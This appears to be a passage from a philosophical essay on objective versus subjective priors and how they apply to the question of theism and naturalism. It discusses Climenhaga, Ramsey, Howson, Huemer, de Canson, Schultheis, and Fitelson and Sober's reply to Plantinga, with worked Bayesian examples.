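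### Climenhaga's case for degrees of support

Climenhaga (2023), in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*, argues that when people say how probable a theory is, they refer to support relations that do not depend on anyone's mind. On this view, even an unconditional probability is a degree of support, namely the support that a priori truths alone give a proposition. Degrees of support in turn determine which credences are rational.

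His argument relies on cases in which somebody reasons well from evidence they already had. Clark enters a room with an urn and learns that it contains three balls, each black or white. He draws a ball, sees that it is white and puts it back. He learns only afterwards that someone tossed a coin to choose between two urns, U1 with two black balls and one white, and U2 with one black ball and two white. How probable is it that this urn is U1?

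Clark gives U1 and U2 a prior of 1/2 each, because of the coin. The probability of drawing white is 1/3 from U1 and 2/3 from U2. Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(U_1 \mid \text{white}) = \frac{\frac12 \times \frac13}{\frac12 \times \frac13 + \frac12 \times \frac23} = \frac13$$

This answer is clearly correct, but the numbers on the right-hand side of the theorem can't be Clark's current credences. He already knows that he drew a white ball, so his credence that he did is 1, whichever urn he drew from. With likelihoods of 1 and priors of 1/2, the theorem would give a posterior of 1/2. The numbers can't be his credences before the draw either, because he had not yet thought of U1 or U2.

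One could answer that these probabilities are the credences Clark should have had at the start of his life, if he had considered every possibility. Climenhaga replies with the case of Ernest, who is placed in an urn at birth and comes out holding a white ball. The first thing Ernest learns is that the ball is white, and he has no credences before then. Years later he hears about the coin and the two urns. He should reason exactly as Clark did, yet he never had a credence below 1 that the ball was white.

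The credences could instead belong to an ideally rational being. Climenhaga's third character, Conrad, learns that conscious life would exist if and only if a ball drawn at the beginning of the universe was white. The urns and the coin are as before, so the existence of conscious beings lowers the probability of U1 from 1/2 to 1/3. But any rational being would already know that conscious beings exist, and would give that fact a probability of 1 on either urn.

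A defender of credences can still appeal to an ideal reasoner who has no evidence at all, not even of its own consciousness. Climenhaga doubts that such a reasoner could have the concept of consciousness. He adds that the calculation uses only the contents of the urns and the rule linking the ball to conscious life, so the imaginary reasoner is unnecessary.

This last point is persuasive. The cases show that the probabilities in a good calculation need not be anyone's actual credences. Conrad's case also matters for naturalism, because people cite the existence of conscious beings as evidence for or against it. But the cases don't show where the probabilities come from when there is no coin to toss or set of balls to count.

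Climenhaga also distinguishes his thesis from the claim that each body of evidence supports a hypothesis to exactly one degree. There might be several equally good measures of support, and each person might be free to adopt any of them. Ruth and Omar would then both be talking about objective support, and both could be rational. If there is only one measure, at most one of them is right. So someone can accept that "probably" refers to degrees of support and still think that priors are largely a matter of choice.

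### Basic and non-basic probabilities

Some probabilities determine others, much as an object's mass and the strength of gravity determine its weight. In *The structure of epistemic probabilities* (2019), Climenhaga calls a probability basic if no other probabilities determine it. He argues that the basic ones are the probabilities of simple propositions given whatever would directly explain them. The contents of an urn help to explain which ball comes out, so the probability of drawing white from U1 is basic, and anyone who understands the description can see that it is 1/3. The probability of U1 given a white ball is the probability of a cause given its effect, so it is non-basic and one has to calculate it.

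Carnap's system instead treats the probabilities of complete state-descriptions as basic. Climenhaga objects that this reverses the way people find them. People calculate the probability that the urn is U1 and the ball is white by multiplying the probability of U1, 1/2, by the probability of white given U1, 1/3. They don't start with the resulting 1/6 and use it to learn that U1 gives white a probability of 1/3.

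On Climenhaga's account, priors and likelihoods are the same kind of probability. For example, the probability of U1 given that someone tosses a coin to choose the urn is 1/2. That same probability is a prior for someone who knows about the coin and wants to learn from the ball which urn was chosen, and a likelihood for someone who knows that the urn is U1 and wonders whether a coin was involved. So it can't be true in general that likelihoods are objective and priors are subjective.

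The priors of most scientific hypotheses are non-basic. Darwin's theory needed a very old Earth, so its probability before anyone looked at living things depended on the probability that the Earth was old enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the theory had a probability of 0.4 if the Earth was old and 0.01 if it was young. If the probability of an old Earth was 0.3, the theory's prior was about 0.13. If geological evidence then raised the probability of an old Earth to 0.95, the prior rose to about 0.38.

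Naturalism is harder to treat this way. If it is true, nothing outside nature explains why, so there may be no deeper hypothesis from which to calculate its prior. One could add up the probabilities of the specific naturalistic views, but those views would need priors too. Climenhaga leaves open how far back explanations go and how basic probabilities get their values. Given his distinction, the prior of a scientific theory can often come from background theories, but a prior for the whole of reality probably can't.

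### Judging the posterior directly

The formula that links prior and posterior works in either direction. Ruth might therefore refuse to start with a prior. She could consider all the evidence, judge that naturalism is 90 per cent probable, and work out the prior afterwards.

On Climenhaga's account the posterior depends on the prior, but it doesn't follow that people must know the prior first, just as they can weigh an object without knowing its mass. In Huemer's chemical example, people are surer that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen than they are of any number for the prior of that hypothesis, and they can reasonably conclude that the prior was not tiny.

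Judging a probability is unlike weighing an object, however, because weight has effects that one can measure and a degree of support has none. Climenhaga allows that people can sometimes see a less basic a priori truth more easily than the truths it depends on, because they grasp those truths implicitly. If Ruth's 90 per cent is more than a guess, it probably reflects an implicit prior, a view of how plausible naturalism is apart from the evidence.

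Miller also holds that a posterior is no easier to know than the prior it implies, and he bases his optimism about intrinsic probabilities on this claim. But his argument shows only that the two are equally knowable, so a sceptic can reply that if nobody knows the prior of theism, nobody knows its posterior either.

Calculating the prior back from the posterior is still a useful check. Suppose someone thinks that theism is 50 per cent probable, but that the evidence favours its negation by 1,000 to 1. They are then committed to a prior for theism of 0.999. If this seems absurd, they have to change their posterior or their view of the evidence. The calculated prior is only as precise as the likelihood ratio, though.

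Ruth also can't use the result to defend her posterior. If Omar asks why 90 per cent is right, a prior she derived from the 90 per cent gives him no further reason to accept it.

### Ramsey's objection

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey thought that Keynes's relations did not exist. In "Truth and Probability" (1926) he wrote that he did not perceive them and suspected that others didn't either, since people agree so little about which relation holds between any two propositions. The simplest pairs should be the easiest to judge, but nobody claims to know how probable "this is red" makes "that is blue". People agree that the probability of a coin landing heads is 1/2, but Ramsey said that none of them can state exactly what evidence that probability is relative to.

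He had already raised a related objection in a review of Keynes's book (Ramsey 1922). He argued that when there are infinitely many possibilities, like the points on a line, every principle for assigning probabilities leads to contradiction, and the natural conclusion is that no probability relation exists in such cases. He thought there was also none between unrelated claims, such as "my carpet is blue" and "Napoleon was a great general".

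Rationalists hold that some inferences can be justified a priori. Hasan's *In Defense of Rationalism about Abductive Inference* gives a rationalist reply to Ramsey's criticism of Keynes. Keynes's defenders need not say that every pair of propositions stands in a probability relation, or that people can see every such relation. Some simple mathematical claims entail others although the entailment is extremely hard to prove, and nobody concludes that entailment is an illusion. So Ramsey's examples of the carpet and the coloured patches show only that some pairs of propositions have no probability relation, or have one that people cannot see.

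Hasan then offers cases in which people do seem to see a probability. If someone draws a disc from a random angle, the drawing will probably show an ellipse, and only rarely a perfect circle or a line. Two separate pencils will rarely look as if they meet at their tips to form a corner. In another example, which Hasan takes from Huemer, a computer gives a random colour to each position in a 1,000 by 1,000 grid. The result will almost certainly be meaningless static rather than a recognisable face.

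Hasan concedes that these judgments rest on seeing that specific possibilities, such as the different angles of view, are equally likely, rather than on simply perceiving a relation. He says that people can see this in clear cases without a general principle of indifference, just as logic students can see that a conclusion follows before they learn any rules. Huemer's appeal to intuition also requires no complete theory of the constraints on priors.

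This is hard to settle by introspection. The philosopher Richard Fumerton, whom Hasan quotes, argues that anyone who wants to avoid radical scepticism, while insisting that people must be aware of their reasons, should accept probability relations like Keynes's. But he doesn't find himself aware of any, and strongly suspects that they are an illusion. Climenhaga's answer, which does not depend on introspection, is that we have reason to believe in degrees of support if they are needed to explain why ordinary probabilistic reasoning is sound, even if they lack some of the features that Keynes gave them.

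Ramsey's objection is weak against the disc and the grid, where almost everyone agrees and the description shows which possibilities are equally likely. It is much stronger against a prior for naturalism, because thoughtful people disagree widely about that prior and no description of the alternatives is neutral enough to show which are equally likely. If one person claims to see that the prior is 0.5 and another that it is 0.1, they have little with which to persuade each other.

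### Recent doubts, and credences as thoughts about probability

Patrick Suppes wrote in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* that hardly anyone still defended a view like Keynes's. That is no longer fair, if it ever was, but many philosophers still doubt such views. Hedden, who defends objective support, describes his subjectivist opponents as holding that evidence supports a hypothesis only relative to someone's standards for weighing evidence, and that no set of standards is privileged. On their view, the only exceptions are when the evidence proves or refutes the hypothesis.

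Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, lists further worries. One is how anyone knows that support comes in numbers that obey the probability axioms. Another is how a single function could contain the support relations between all propositions, and how people could find out about it. A third is whether there is a correct probability, given our evidence, that it rained in Rome on the first day of the year 0, or a correct probability for this given no evidence at all. Lennertz is moderately optimistic that such claims can be objectively true, but does not argue for it.

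*Belief about Probability* (Buchanan and Dogramaci 2024) replies to sceptics with an example. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether the next toss will use a coin with two heads or one with two tails. After the first toss, the physical chance that the next one lands heads is either 0 or 1, and people's credences could be anything. Yet there is an obvious sense in which the probability is 1/2, which Buchanan and Dogramaci call the evidential probability. They think it would take a very powerful argument to show that it doesn't exist.

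They then propose that a credence is a belief about evidential probability. To be 70 per cent confident of rain is to believe that rain has an evidential probability of 0.7. On their proposal, the number is part of what the person believes, whereas on the usual view it measures the strength of the belief. A credence can therefore be true or false. They also assume that a body of evidence never gives a proposition two different probabilities.

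If they are right, Ruth can't avoid Omar's challenge by saying that two thirds is only her credence. Her credence would be a claim about what the evidence supports, and since Omar has the same evidence and a different credence, at least one of them would be mistaken. However, Buchanan and Dogramaci let a sceptic deny that there is a precise evidential probability where people have no precise credence, as with rain in Paris exactly 100 years from now. Naturalism could be such a case.

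A well-known objection concerns Amy, who is waiting for a package. A reliable mathematician tells her that it has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true. Amy can't tell whether the claim is true. She knows that her evidence settles whether the package has arrived, so the evidential probability that it has is either 0 or 1. Yet it seems reasonable for her to have a credence of about 0.5. If a credence were a belief about evidential probability, she would have to believe that the probability is 0.5, which she knows to be false.

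Lennertz replies that people can accept a claim when deciding what to do without believing it. Amy may accept that the probability is 0.5 when she plans her day. If accepting is one of the thoughts that make up credences, the theory can be kept, but not all credences are then beliefs.

People who are unsure whether the God of theism is possible may be in Amy's position. If one of the arguments that theism is incoherent is sound, a priori truths rule theism out, and its degree of support is 0 on any evidence. But someone who can't tell whether the argument is sound may reasonably have a credence in theism well above 0. Their reasonable credence then differs from the degree to which the evidence supports theism, even if that degree is objective.

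## The subjective Bayesian view that coherent priors are enough

Ramsey rejected Keynes's relations but kept probability, which he treated in "Truth and Probability" as a theory of consistency for partial beliefs, an extension of ordinary logic. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached a similar view in the 1930s, and Leonard Savage, Richard Jeffrey, Colin Howson and Peter Urbach developed it further. On this view, Ruth's prior of 0.5 for naturalism and Omar's prior of 0.1 are both acceptable, as long as each fits that person's other credences.

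### Priors as premises

Deductive logic determines which conclusions follow from which premises, but not which premises to start from. Howson (2000), in *Hume's Problem*, holds that probability works the same way, with priors and likelihoods as the premises and posteriors as the conclusions. If Omar has a prior of 0.1 and accepts a likelihood ratio of 2, consistency requires a posterior of about 0.18. Probability theory doesn't determine whether 0.1 was a good prior, just as logic doesn't determine whether all swans are white.

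Howson counts it as a strength that the probability axioms do not determine priors. David Hume argued that past observations alone cannot justify beliefs about the future. Howson agrees and concludes that every sound inductive inference needs an assumption that gives some possibilities more weight than others. In Bayesian reasoning, the prior is that assumption. If the axioms could fix the probability of a scientific theory without a prior, Hume would have been wrong.

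The statistician R. A. Fisher objected that subjective probabilities measure only psychological tendencies and are useless to science. Howson answers that although credences belong to particular people, the rules for combining them apply to everyone. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Many people would take a positive result to mean a 95 per cent chance of disease. The correct figure is about 2 per cent, and anyone who accepts these figures but answers 95 per cent has made a mistake. However, the prior in this example comes from a known frequency, and there is no such frequency for naturalism.

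Most subjectivists say that every coherent prior is rational. Howson and Urbach instead deny that the idea of a rational prior makes sense. On their view, calling Omar's prior irrational is like calling a single premise invalid.

### A Dutch book

To argue that credences should obey the probability axioms, de Finetti first took a person's probability for a proposition to be the value to them of a contract that pays one pound of gold if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise (Skyrms, *Coherence*).

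Someone with a credence of 0.75 in naturalism and 0.30 in its negation should be willing to pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if naturalism is true, and $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these figures to show that a person who buys both tickets loses $5 whether or not naturalism is true.

| | Naturalism true | Naturalism false |
|---|---|---|
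| Ticket on naturalism, bought for $75 | +$25 | −$75 |
| Ticket on its negation, bought for $30 | −$30 | +$70 |
| **Total** | **−$5** | **−$5** |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. If a person had credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.3 in its negation, they would sell a $100 bet on each for a total of $90 and have to pay out $100. If the credences summed to more than 1, the person would lose by buying both bets. Only credences that sum to 1 avoid both losses, and similar bets guarantee a loss for anyone who violates the other probability axioms. Philosophers have extended the argument to conditionalization.

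Nobody could ever settle a bet on naturalism, and some people hate gambling so much that they would refuse a ticket at any price, however confident they were, but Howson replies that the argument doesn't require anyone to bet. The two tickets together are certain to pay $100, so a person who values them at $105 is putting two values on the same thing. The fault is this inconsistency, which the lost $5 only makes visible.

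Others find this too close to a practical argument and appeal to accuracy instead. They measure the error of a credence by its squared distance from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. If naturalism is true, credences of 0.75 in naturalism and 0.30 in its negation have a total error of 0.1525, while credences of 0.725 and 0.275 have a total error of 0.15125. If naturalism is false, the totals are 1.0525 and 1.05125. The coherent pair is more accurate either way, so the incoherent person could have done better without knowing whether naturalism is true.

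These arguments give good reasons to be coherent, but they can't distinguish between Ruth and Omar. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are coherent, as are 0.1 and 0.9, or 0.999999 and 0.000001.

### How evidence brings opinions together

Critics object that this view makes the strength of the evidence depend on who is assessing it. Subjectivists usually reply with the convergence theorems, which show that under certain conditions people with different priors approach the truth, and therefore each other, as they conditionalize on more evidence.

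Suppose two people draw marbles from an urn, putting each one back, and 70 per cent of the marbles are green. The first person starts as if they had seen one green marble and one of another colour. The second starts as if they had seen one green marble and nine of other colours. Each person's probability that the next marble is green is the share of green among all the marbles they have seen, including the imaginary ones.

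| Marbles drawn | Green | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Bayesians say that the evidence swamps the priors, and a single very strong piece of evidence can be enough to do this. With a likelihood ratio of 1,000, a prior of 0.01 becomes a posterior of 0.91, and a prior of 0.9 becomes 0.9999. Two people who began 89 percentage points apart end up 9 points apart, and both think the hypothesis very probable.

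The convergence theorems hold only under certain conditions. Huemer notes in *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning* that they typically require everyone to agree at the start on which propositions have a probability of 0. One theorem, by James Hawthorne, assumes that people agree on whether each piece of evidence counts for or against a hypothesis, though they may disagree about how much. The evidence must also keep arriving, and the rival hypotheses must give it different probabilities, so the theorems don't cover cases like the brain in a vat. Some theorems show only that each person must be certain, by their own priors, that their opinion will converge on the truth, which is weaker than a guarantee from a neutral standpoint.

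### Whether theism and naturalism meet the conditions

Someone convinced that the God of theism is impossible may give theism a prior of 0, while someone who thinks God exists necessarily may give it a prior of 1. No evidence with a finite likelihood ratio will bring their probabilities any closer.

People with less extreme priors need a supply of evidence, and there is only one universe to observe. The nearest thing to repeated draws of marbles is the long series of natural phenomena that scientists have explained without mentioning God. But many theists expect God to work through orderly laws. Suppose they think each success has a probability of 0.98 if theism is true and 0.99 if naturalism is true. Each success then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.01 in favor of naturalism, and it would take about 680 of them to reach a combined ratio of 1,000, even if each counted as independent evidence.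 Theists who think God would always leave a natural explanation to find will give the successes the same probability on both views, so no number of successes will change their odds.

The largest obstacle is disagreement about likelihoods. The example has so far stipulated that Ruth and Omar agree on them. Suppose instead that both start with a prior of 0.5 but disagree about the likelihoods of ten facts, such as the existence of suffering, the existence of consciousness and the reports of religious experience. Ruth thinks that each fact, given the earlier ones, is twice as probable if naturalism is true as if it is false. Omar thinks that each is half as probable. After ten facts, Ruth's likelihood ratio is 1,024 and her posterior for naturalism is 0.999, while Omar's ratio is 1/1,024 and his posterior is 0.001. They started with the same prior and neither has broken a rule, but their posteriors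 have moved far apart and would move further apart with more evidence of this kind.

Real disputes are rarely so lopsided. Many theists accept that suffering is some evidence against theism, and many naturalists accept that there is some evidence for it. If Ruth and Omar found a fact with an agreed likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favour of naturalism, Omar's probability for naturalism would rise from 0.1 to 0.99. But the theorems give no reason to expect that anyone will find such a fact.

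### Huemer's charge of scepticism

Huemer's main objection would remain even if every condition of the convergence theorems held. Under those theorems, enough evidence will bring two given sets of priors together. Under his Divergence Principle, for any given evidence, some pair of coherent priors will leave people as far apart as one likes. Both are true. In the urn example, the two people in the table almost agree after 1,000 draws, but a third person, who started out as if they had seen one green marble and 99,999 others, still gives a green marble a probability of about 0.007.

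Huemer thinks that only divergence matters for objectivity, for two reasons. First, if agreement makes a conclusion objective, it has to be agreement among all rational people, not just some of them. Second, people hold their beliefs now, on limited evidence, and the fact that a million more draws would settle the matter doesn't justify anyone's present belief about the urn.

Huemer next considers the claim that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen. Most people would say that there are good reasons to believe it, that we are justified in believing it, that we know it, and that it would be irrational, on present evidence, to think that water consists of sodium and uranium. On the subjective view, someone who knew every experimental result could deny all four statements and still be fully rational, as long as their prior was coherent and favoured the sodium and uranium theory. Huemer concludes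 that subjective Bayesianism is a form of scepticism.

Subjectivists may say that the ordinary prior is justified but that its rivals are too. Huemer responds with the example of a woman who is almost certain that there are eleven purple lions within a million miles of her. When asked why, she says that a credence of 0.999999 violates no law of probability. This is true, but it is no reason to believe in the lions. Huemer adds that subjectivists must think themselves lucky, because they believe that their own priors lead to the truth and that countless others would have led them far from it, yet hold that they had no reason to prefer their own.

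A subjectivist could make the word "justified" relative to the speaker. A chemist would then be right to say that we are justified in believing in hydrogen and oxygen, and a defender of sodium and uranium would be right to deny it. This allows ordinary claims about justification to be true, but the two people no longer contradict each other, though they plainly mean to.

### What subjectivists can answer

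Howson would accept part of the charge. He agrees with Hume that no sound argument leads from observation alone to our scientific theories. But he denies that this makes it a mistake to rely on them, since the assumptions that scientists habitually make may well be reliable, even if nobody can prove it. A subjectivist can also call the purple-lion belief false, reckless and a bad basis for planning a walk, but cannot say that the woman has reasoned badly. Howson and Huemer agree that evidence supports a theory only given an assumption that doesn't come from evidence. They disagree about whether that assumption can be justified.

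de Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, strengthens Howson's position with an idea from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce held that inquiry cannot begin by doubting everything. People start with the beliefs they already have, and only changes of belief need a justification. On this picture the demand that Ruth defend her prior from scratch is a demand that no inquirer could meet, and the proper question is how she should revise her opinion when she learns something new.

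De Canson then argues that the position fails on its own terms. Under conditionalization, people should change their old opinions as little as the new evidence allows. If those opinions are mere prejudices, it is hard to see why anyone should preserve as much of them as possible. The rule makes sense only if the priors already have some merit, an assumption Howson had hoped to avoid.

One way out is to read the rule more weakly. De Canson distinguishes two versions:

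- If a person has a given prior, they ought to adopt the matching posterior.
- A person ought not to combine a given prior with a posterior that doesn't match it.

The second, weaker version avoids the objection because it doesn't require anyone to trust a prejudice. It is also closer to deductive logic, which forbids people to accept the premises of a valid argument while rejecting its conclusion but doesn't require them to accept the conclusion. However, it gives Ruth no guidance about what to believe. On this version, she would be wrong to go from a prior of 0.5 and a likelihood ratio of 2 to a posterior of 0.9, but she has no obligation to be two thirds confident in naturalism.

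*Beliefs About the Unobserved* (de Canson 2020) collects passages showing that the leading subjectivists themselves wanted more than coherence. Ramsey wrote that if one of eight people has a name beginning with A, and we know nothing else relevant, we should all give each person a probability of 1/8. De Finetti allowed that comparing his earlier probability judgments with what actually happened could influence his later ones. Jeffrey rejected the slogan "anything goes" and described choosing credences as an art of judgment that depends on the subject matter. Jeffrey's view is a sensible answer to the purple lions, because someone with experience of lions has the skill to see that the credence is absurd. But on this view coherence is not enough, and nobody has a record of successful judgments about whole universes from which to learn the art.

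A subjectivist can accept the scepticism. de Canson (2022), in *Why Subjectivism?*, argues that the dispute is about what rationality is. Most Bayesians ask which credences would best serve the aims of inquiry, such as accuracy or successful action, and by that standard the purple-lion credence does badly. One can instead ask which credences our means of inquiry support. Observation supports credences about what we have observed, and reason supports credences about logic and mathematics. If we have no other means, nothing supports one coherent credence about the unobserved over another. de Canson grants that this is scepticism about induction and a bad predicament, but holds that the view could still be true.

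The argument depends on the claim that reason and observation cannot combine to show how strongly evidence supports a conclusion about the unobserved. Keynes, Climenhaga and Hasan reject this claim, while de Canson relies on Ramsey's doubts to defend it. Someone who finds it obvious that a randomly coloured grid will almost certainly look like static has a reason to reject the claim, at least for some cases.

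### Whether one body of evidence permits several credences

There is a large middle ground between the view that every coherent prior is rational and the view that only one is. Schultheis (2018) introduces the debate in *Belief and Evidence* with two jurors, Matt and Abby, who have seen the same evidence in a murder case. Matt is confident that the defendant is innocent, and Abby is confident that he is guilty. Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to any proposition, which implies that at least one juror's attitude is not rational. Permissivism is the view that some bodies of evidence permit more than one. Perhaps Matt prefers simple hypotheses, Abby prefers complex ones that explain more, and both preferences are reasonable.

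Permissivism fits everyday experience, since well-informed and careful people disagree all the time. Roger White, who gave uniqueness its standard formulation in 2005, thought this fit was misleading. Suppose Matt knows that the evidence permits both confidence that a defendant is guilty and confidence that he is innocent. Matt could study the evidence for weeks, or he could swallow a pill that gives him one of the two opinions at random. Either way, he would end up with an opinion the evidence permits. If the pill seems a ridiculous way to pursue the truth, then Matt must think that careful study points towards one answer. White also argued that evidence cannot, on balance, support both a claim and its negation.

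Permissivists such as Miriam Schoenfield reply that people judge evidence by their own standards of reasoning and expect those standards to lead to the truth. So Matt has a reason to avoid the pill, because it may give him an opinion that is probably false by his standards. The evidence supports innocence by Matt's standards and guilt by Abby's, but it doesn't support both verdicts by any one set of standards.

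The reply holds for Ruth and Omar. Ruth, with a credence of two thirds in naturalism, expects a squared error of 0.22 from her own credence and 0.46 from Omar's. Omar expects 0.15 from his own and 0.38 from Ruth's. So each has a reason to keep their own opinion rather than pick one by lottery. But everyone with coherent credences has the same kind of reason, including the woman with the purple lions, so a permissivist can't use it to decide which standards to allow.

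Schultheis offers a different argument against the middle ground. Suppose the evidence permits any credence in guilt from 0.3 to 0.7. Matt can't identify the limits exactly, just as he can't judge the height of a distant tree to the inch. If his credence is 0.3, he should suspect that the lower limit might be 0.4, which would make his credence irrational. But he can be sure that 0.5 is rational. Schultheis argues that it is unreasonable to hold a credence that may be irrational when one knows of another that certainly isn't. So a credence of 0.3 is not rational, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning applies to the edge of any range.

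The argument doesn't apply to uniqueness. If exactly one credence is rational and Matt is unsure which, he has no safe alternative to move to. As Schultheis notes, it doesn't apply to extreme subjective Bayesianism either, because that view permits almost every credence, so Matt needn't worry that his is near the limit. It is a problem only for moderate permissivists, who can answer that a person should aim at the truth rather than at the credence most likely to be rational. If Matt's assessment is 0.3, he would expect a move to 0.5 to make his credence less accurate. Schultheis considers a similar worry and replies that more rational credences are generally more accurate. That seems right as a rule of thumb, but it isn't obvious that it should override Matt's own reading of the evidence in a particular case.

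### Two reasonable people and naturalism

If uniqueness is true, Ruth or Omar has made a mistake, though they may not be able to find out which of them did, and the mistake may be blameless. If extreme subjective Bayesianism is true, neither has made a mistake, and neither would someone who gave naturalism a probability of one in a million.

On a moderate view, the answer depends on the strength of the evidence as well as on the permitted priors. Huemer, who needs only some limits on priors, imagines a rule that they must lie between 0.1 and 0.9. If the likelihood ratio is 100, the permitted posteriors run from 0.917 to 0.999, so rational people may differ over the exact figure but all think the hypothesis very probable. With Ruth and Omar's ratio of 2, the permitted posteriors run from 0.18 to 0.95, so one rational person may think naturalism probable and another improbable. Every permitted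 prior leads to a posterior above one half only if the ratio exceeds 9.

Huemer thinks this explains why people have firmer opinions about the present probability of evolution than about its probability before any evidence. Strong evidence leads from a wide range of reasonable priors to a narrow range of reasonable conclusions. For naturalism, people dispute the strength of the evidence as well as the priors, so the range may not have narrowed.

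## Comparing theism and naturalism by likelihoods alone

Ruth and Omar can disagree about how probable naturalism is and still agree that some fact is twice as probable under naturalism as under theism. Likelihoodists hold that such a comparison can show which hypothesis the evidence favours, even if neither has a prior probability. The view's best-known defenders are the statistician Richard Royall and Elliott Sober, Fitelson's co-author in the reply to Plantinga.

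Sober accepts priors that rest on observed frequencies or on a well-supported theory, but not those that rest on the principle of indifference. By this standard, we can assign a prior to the hypothesis that a patient has a certain disease, because doctors can count how many people have it, but not to naturalism.

### The law of likelihood

The central principle is the law of likelihood, by which evidence E favours hypothesis H₁ over hypothesis H₂ if and only if E is more probable given H₁ than given H₂. The likelihood ratio of H₁ to H₂ measures how strongly E favours H₁. Likelihoodists report this ratio and say nothing about the prior odds.

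Sober's *Evidence and Evolution* starts from three questions that Royall distinguished: how the evidence bears on the hypotheses, what to believe, and what to do. In the earlier disease-test example, a positive result favours disease over health by 20 to 1, whoever takes the test. What to believe also depends on the prior. After a positive result, the probability of disease is about 2 per cent for someone picked at random, but about 95 per cent for a patient at a clinic where half the patients have it. What to do depends on the consequences of each action as well. At 2 per cent, a doctor might order a second test but would not operate.

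Likelihoodists therefore don't have to choose between priors that need a justification and priors that only report someone's initial opinion. But they can't claim that naturalism is probably true, only that the evidence favours it over a specific rival.

On the ratio definition of conditional probability, P(E | H) has no value unless H has one, so likelihoodists must treat some likelihoods as basic, as Hájek does. This is easier to do for hypotheses that state chances than for naturalism, which states none. Neels (2021), in *Interpreting the Probabilities in Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, raises a related problem for theists who think that God exists in every possible world. If the probabilities are objective features of reality, these theists must give naturalism a probability of 0, and then nothing has a probability given naturalism. So they can't say that a fact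 is objectively improbable given naturalism, though Plantinga prefers to read the probabilities in his own argument as objective.

### Plantinga's argument about reliable minds

Plantinga's preliminary argument against evolutionary naturalism, the combination of naturalism and current evolutionary theory, seems at first to need no prior for that view. Plantinga argues that if the view is true, human ways of forming beliefs are unlikely to be generally reliable, because natural selection rewards useful behaviour and false beliefs can produce it. In one of his examples, a prehistoric man named Paul wants a tiger to eat him, but his false beliefs keep leading him to safety.

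Fitelson and Sober reply that selection can act only on variants that actually occur. Zebras don't fend off lions with machine guns because no ancestral zebra had one. So our being able to imagine Paul doesn't show that useful false beliefs were as likely to evolve as useful true ones.

Suppose, however, that the low likelihood is correct. Let R be the claim that human minds are generally reliable, and let R have a probability of 0.1 given evolutionary naturalism (an invented figure). Plantinga sets the probability of R close to 1, because he believes it. Bayes' theorem then gives

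$$P(\text{evolutionary naturalism} \mid R) \approx \frac{0.1 \times P(\text{evolutionary naturalism})}{1}$$

The result can't exceed about 0.1, however high the prior.

Plantinga also assumed that evolutionary naturalism and traditional theism have comparable priors and are the only significant alternatives. Fitelson and Sober show that these assumptions, taken together, contradict the probability axioms. If each view has a prior of about 0.5, and theism makes R certain, the probability of R is

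$$0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.55$$

This is nowhere near 1. Fitelson and Sober consider two ways out.

One option is to admit a further theory, X, that also makes R very probable. Suppose that R has a probability of 0.99, that X makes R certain, and that theism and evolutionary naturalism still have equal priors. Then each has a prior of at most about 0.011, and X has a prior of nearly 0.98. Given R, the probability of evolutionary naturalism is about 0.1 per cent and that of theism is about 1 per cent, so anyone who rejects evolutionary naturalism for its low probability should reject theism too.

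The other is to weaken "comparable". Plantinga suggested to Fitelson and Sober that two priors are comparable if a person doesn't believe they are very different. Someone might say only that both lie between 0.05 and 0.95. This removes the contradiction, but the probability of R is close to 1 only if theism has a prior near the top of that range and evolutionary naturalism has one near the bottom. With priors of 0.95 and 0.05, the probability of R is 0.955. So the argument works only for people who were already almost certain of theism before they thought about human minds.

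Much of the trouble comes from setting the probability of R close to 1, which leaves R almost no power to confirm anything, as with Mercury's orbit. Fitelson and Sober compare R to a wet pavement, which is evidence of rain even for someone who can see that it is wet, because pavements are rarely wet. If the probability of R is instead the average of its likelihoods, the prior matters again. With likelihoods of 0.1 and 1, and no third theory, priors of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 for evolutionary naturalism become posteriors of 0.09, 0.47 and 0.91.

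R is also only part of the evidence. The probability of drawing the seven of diamonds from a shuffled standard pack is 1 in 52, but someone who draws it has no reason to doubt that the pack is standard if they have independent evidence that it is. Similarly, we have a great deal of other evidence that human minds evolved.

A likelihoodist could drop the priors and claim only that R favours theism over evolutionary naturalism by 10 to 1, but even this claim depends on how one describes the evidence. Fitelson and Sober point out that people seem to be good at practical judgments that affect survival, worse at philosophy and theology, and prone to systematic errors of reasoning. Suppose that general reliability has a probability of 0.9 on theism and 0.45 on evolutionary naturalism, so that it favours theism by 2 to 1. Suppose also that, given general reliability, this pattern of strengths and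 errors has a probability of 0.3 on theism and 0.8 on evolutionary naturalism. The full description then has a probability of 0.27 on theism and 0.36 on evolutionary naturalism, so it favours evolutionary naturalism by 4 to 3. These numbers are invented, but the same reversal could happen with real ones.

### Hypotheses made to fit the evidence

Fitelson and Sober also object that the argument could be used to replace any probabilistic scientific theory. Suppose quantum mechanics gives an experimental result a probability of 0.9. The hypothesis that God willed exactly this result gives it a probability of 1, so by the law of likelihood the result favours the theistic hypothesis by 10 to 9. After a hundred independent results of this kind, the combined ratio is more than 37,000 to 1, but nobody regards this as a reason to give up quantum mechanics.

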